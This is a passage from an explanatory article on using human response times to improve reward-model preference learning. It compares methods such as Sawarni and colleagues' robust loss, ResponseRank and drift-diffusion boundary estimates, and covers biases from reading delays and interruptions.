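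This is a small improvement on an already good estimate, in a problem with only two features. The target also came entirely from labels, about 140 per person. The labels were therefore informative enough when the researchers knew who gave each one, and response times partly made up for hiding those identities.

### Learning from fewer comparisons

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use response times to learn one shared reward function from fewer comparisons. They assume that everyone has the same rewards, or that the features capture any differences. For linear rewards, they prove that the variance of the usual label-only estimate grows exponentially with the length of theta, while that of their estimate grows linearly. The table of repeated answers above shows a similar pattern. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 multiplies the number of answers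 needed by 18 with labels alone and by less than 2 with response times.

With b = 1, the reward gap r equals the average label divided by the average time. Most datasets ask each question only once, so a developer needs a second model to predict the average time, t-hat. The simplest method then minimises the average of

(z - r × t-hat)².

If t-hat is 10% too high, the estimated gap is about 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise the average of

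(z - (t - t-hat) r0 - r × t-hat)²,

where r0 is a rough estimate of the gap from the labels. The added term largely cancels the error in the predicted time. If t-hat and r0 are both 10% too high, the final estimate is only about 1% too high. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

The researchers tested the loss functions on rewards from randomly generated neural networks, using 2,000 comparisons with simulated choices and response times. Regret is the reward lost by picking the response that the learned model wrongly prefers.

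| Boundary | Measure | Labels only | Simple loss with times | Robust loss with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Squared error | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | Regret | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 2.5 | Squared error | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| 2.5 | Regret | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

At the larger boundary, the robust loss halved the squared error but cut regret by only 18%, because the labels were already enough to recover most of the ranking and the response times mainly corrected the size of the gaps. The simple loss, which also uses response times, reduced regret nearly as much, so most of the reduction came from including the times rather than from the choice of loss. The robust loss also did better in an experiment with about 500,000 images, but the choices and response times in that experiment were simulated using an existing reward model.

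### Ranking times instead of measuring them

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes much less about how people decide, only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar labels, such as those from one annotator. It sorts the labels in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps.

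Suppose an annotator makes one fast choice and one slow one. The method adds a dummy item with a score of 0 at the end of the ranking, so that training pushes both gaps above zero. If the model gives the fast choice a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the probability of the observed ranking is

[exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + 1)] × [exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1)] = 0.49.

If the two gaps were swapped, the probability would be 0.22, so training favours the first assignment. When a group contains only one choice, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix labels with and without response times.

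In tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. A rival method that converted times directly into reward gaps ignored differences in speed between the simulated annotators, and did worse than a model that used no times. Shuffling the times made ResponseRank worse, so the benefit came from the times rather than from the ranking loss alone. Sun and colleagues could have run the same check.

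The results on real language-model comparisons were worse. On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within each annotator and among responses of similar length, but the times still didn't help. Ranking comparisons by how many annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference clear or slight raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and write a justification.

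### When people differ in caution

In the drift-diffusion model, a slow answer can mean either a weak preference or a cautious person. Sun and colleagues use a ratio that equals v/b for someone with boundary b, so caution makes preferences look weaker. But caution also makes choices more consistent, because their log-odds are 2bv. A reader trained on people with b = 1/2 predicts that Paul will pick the short response 62% of the time, while he actually picks it 88% of the time, though it still ranks his responses correctly. Sun and colleagues suggest absorbing the boundary into theta, but the times would also have to be divided by 4b², which requires knowing b or assuming that everyone shares it.

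Echenique and colleagues prove that when boundaries vary between people, their single-lambda estimate converges to the smallest boundary in the population, because the least cautious people answer fastest. Careful people's preferences can then count for very little in the estimated average, which will favour what hasty people prefer. If the estimated boundary is 0.5 and Paul's is 1, for example, his answers contribute an average gap of about 0.12 instead of 1. They recommend a separate boundary for each observable group, such as each task type or labeler pool, and note that the error is small if everyone's boundaries are close together.

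Sawarni and colleagues can learn the rewards up to a scale factor when the boundary is unknown, as long as everyone shares it. ResponseRank avoids the problem by never comparing one annotator's times with another's, so it can't use them to tell which annotator cares more.

### Reading time

People must read both responses before choosing between them, and longer responses take longer to read. If a developer includes reading time in the response time, the ratio of average label to average response time is no longer linear in the reward gap. One example is the user with theta = (6, 3), who values brevity twice as much as detail, when comparisons vary one feature at a time.

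| Reading time included | How many times as valuable as detail brevity appears |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 |
| 0.25 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| Labels only | 1.10 |

As reading time grows, the results of the method that uses response times get closer to those of the method that uses only labels. When reading adds a delay of 0.25, about as long as an average toss-up decision takes, both methods misjudge whether to give up 1.5 units of detail for 1 unit of brevity. Sun and colleagues' theory does not include reading time.

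Echenique and colleagues' boundary estimate is even more sensitive to extra delay. With 5,000 people, a true boundary of 1.25 and an extra delay of 0.1, the formula with two values of lambda gives about 2.3. They correct this by combining three values of lambda, which cancels a constant delay and also estimates it. The correction assumes the delay is the same for everyone on every question, which is unrealistic for texts of different lengths. For these, they suggest adding a feature for reading difficulty to the drift. But that would push the evidence towards one response, while reading delays the decision without favouring either.

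The robust loss corrects errors in predicting the measured decision times but not errors in the measurements themselves. If the developer overstates every decision time by the same amount, t and t-hat shift together, so the correcting term t - t-hat doesn't change. With a true gap of 1 and b = 1, overstating the times by 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.88, and overstating them by 0.05 gives 0.94. Halving the overstatement therefore only halves the estimate's error. This contradicts Sawarni and colleagues' statement that a small error in the assumed delay has only a second-order effect on their estimate, which would mean that halving the delay error reduces the estimate's error to about a quarter.

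A constant delay has no effect on ResponseRank, because it doesn't change the order of an annotator's times. Comparing only responses of similar length reduces the effect of varying delays, but it wasn't enough on MultiPref.

### Interruptions and easy choices

A distracted labeler affects the methods very differently. Suppose 20 people answer a comparison, each with a gap of 6, one unit of time is 40 seconds, and one person is interrupted for two minutes. The average time nearly triples, and Sun and colleagues' ratio gives an estimated gap of 2.1. The weights of Echenique and colleagues give the interrupted answer almost no influence, so the estimate falls only to about 5.7.

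Their weights are vulnerable to accidental fast clicks instead. A click after 0.4 seconds gets a weight of 48, enough to move the average of 20 people by 2.4. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in their theoretical analysis, which limits the effect of any one interruption but introduces a small bias. In ResponseRank, an interruption can at most move a choice to the bottom of its group.

A deeper problem is that people may choose quickly because a comparison is easy, even when the difference matters little to them. They can reject a response with an obvious spelling error almost immediately, so the drift-diffusion model would overvalue spelling just as the Bradley-Terry model does. Asking labelers for their willingness to pay avoids confusing ease with importance.

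Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so developers can't apply these methods to most existing labels. Echenique and colleagues argue that recording times would cost almost nothing. The MultiPref results suggest that timing should stop when the labeler chooses, before any further questions. Recording when the labeler finishes reading would also help by separating reading time from decision time.
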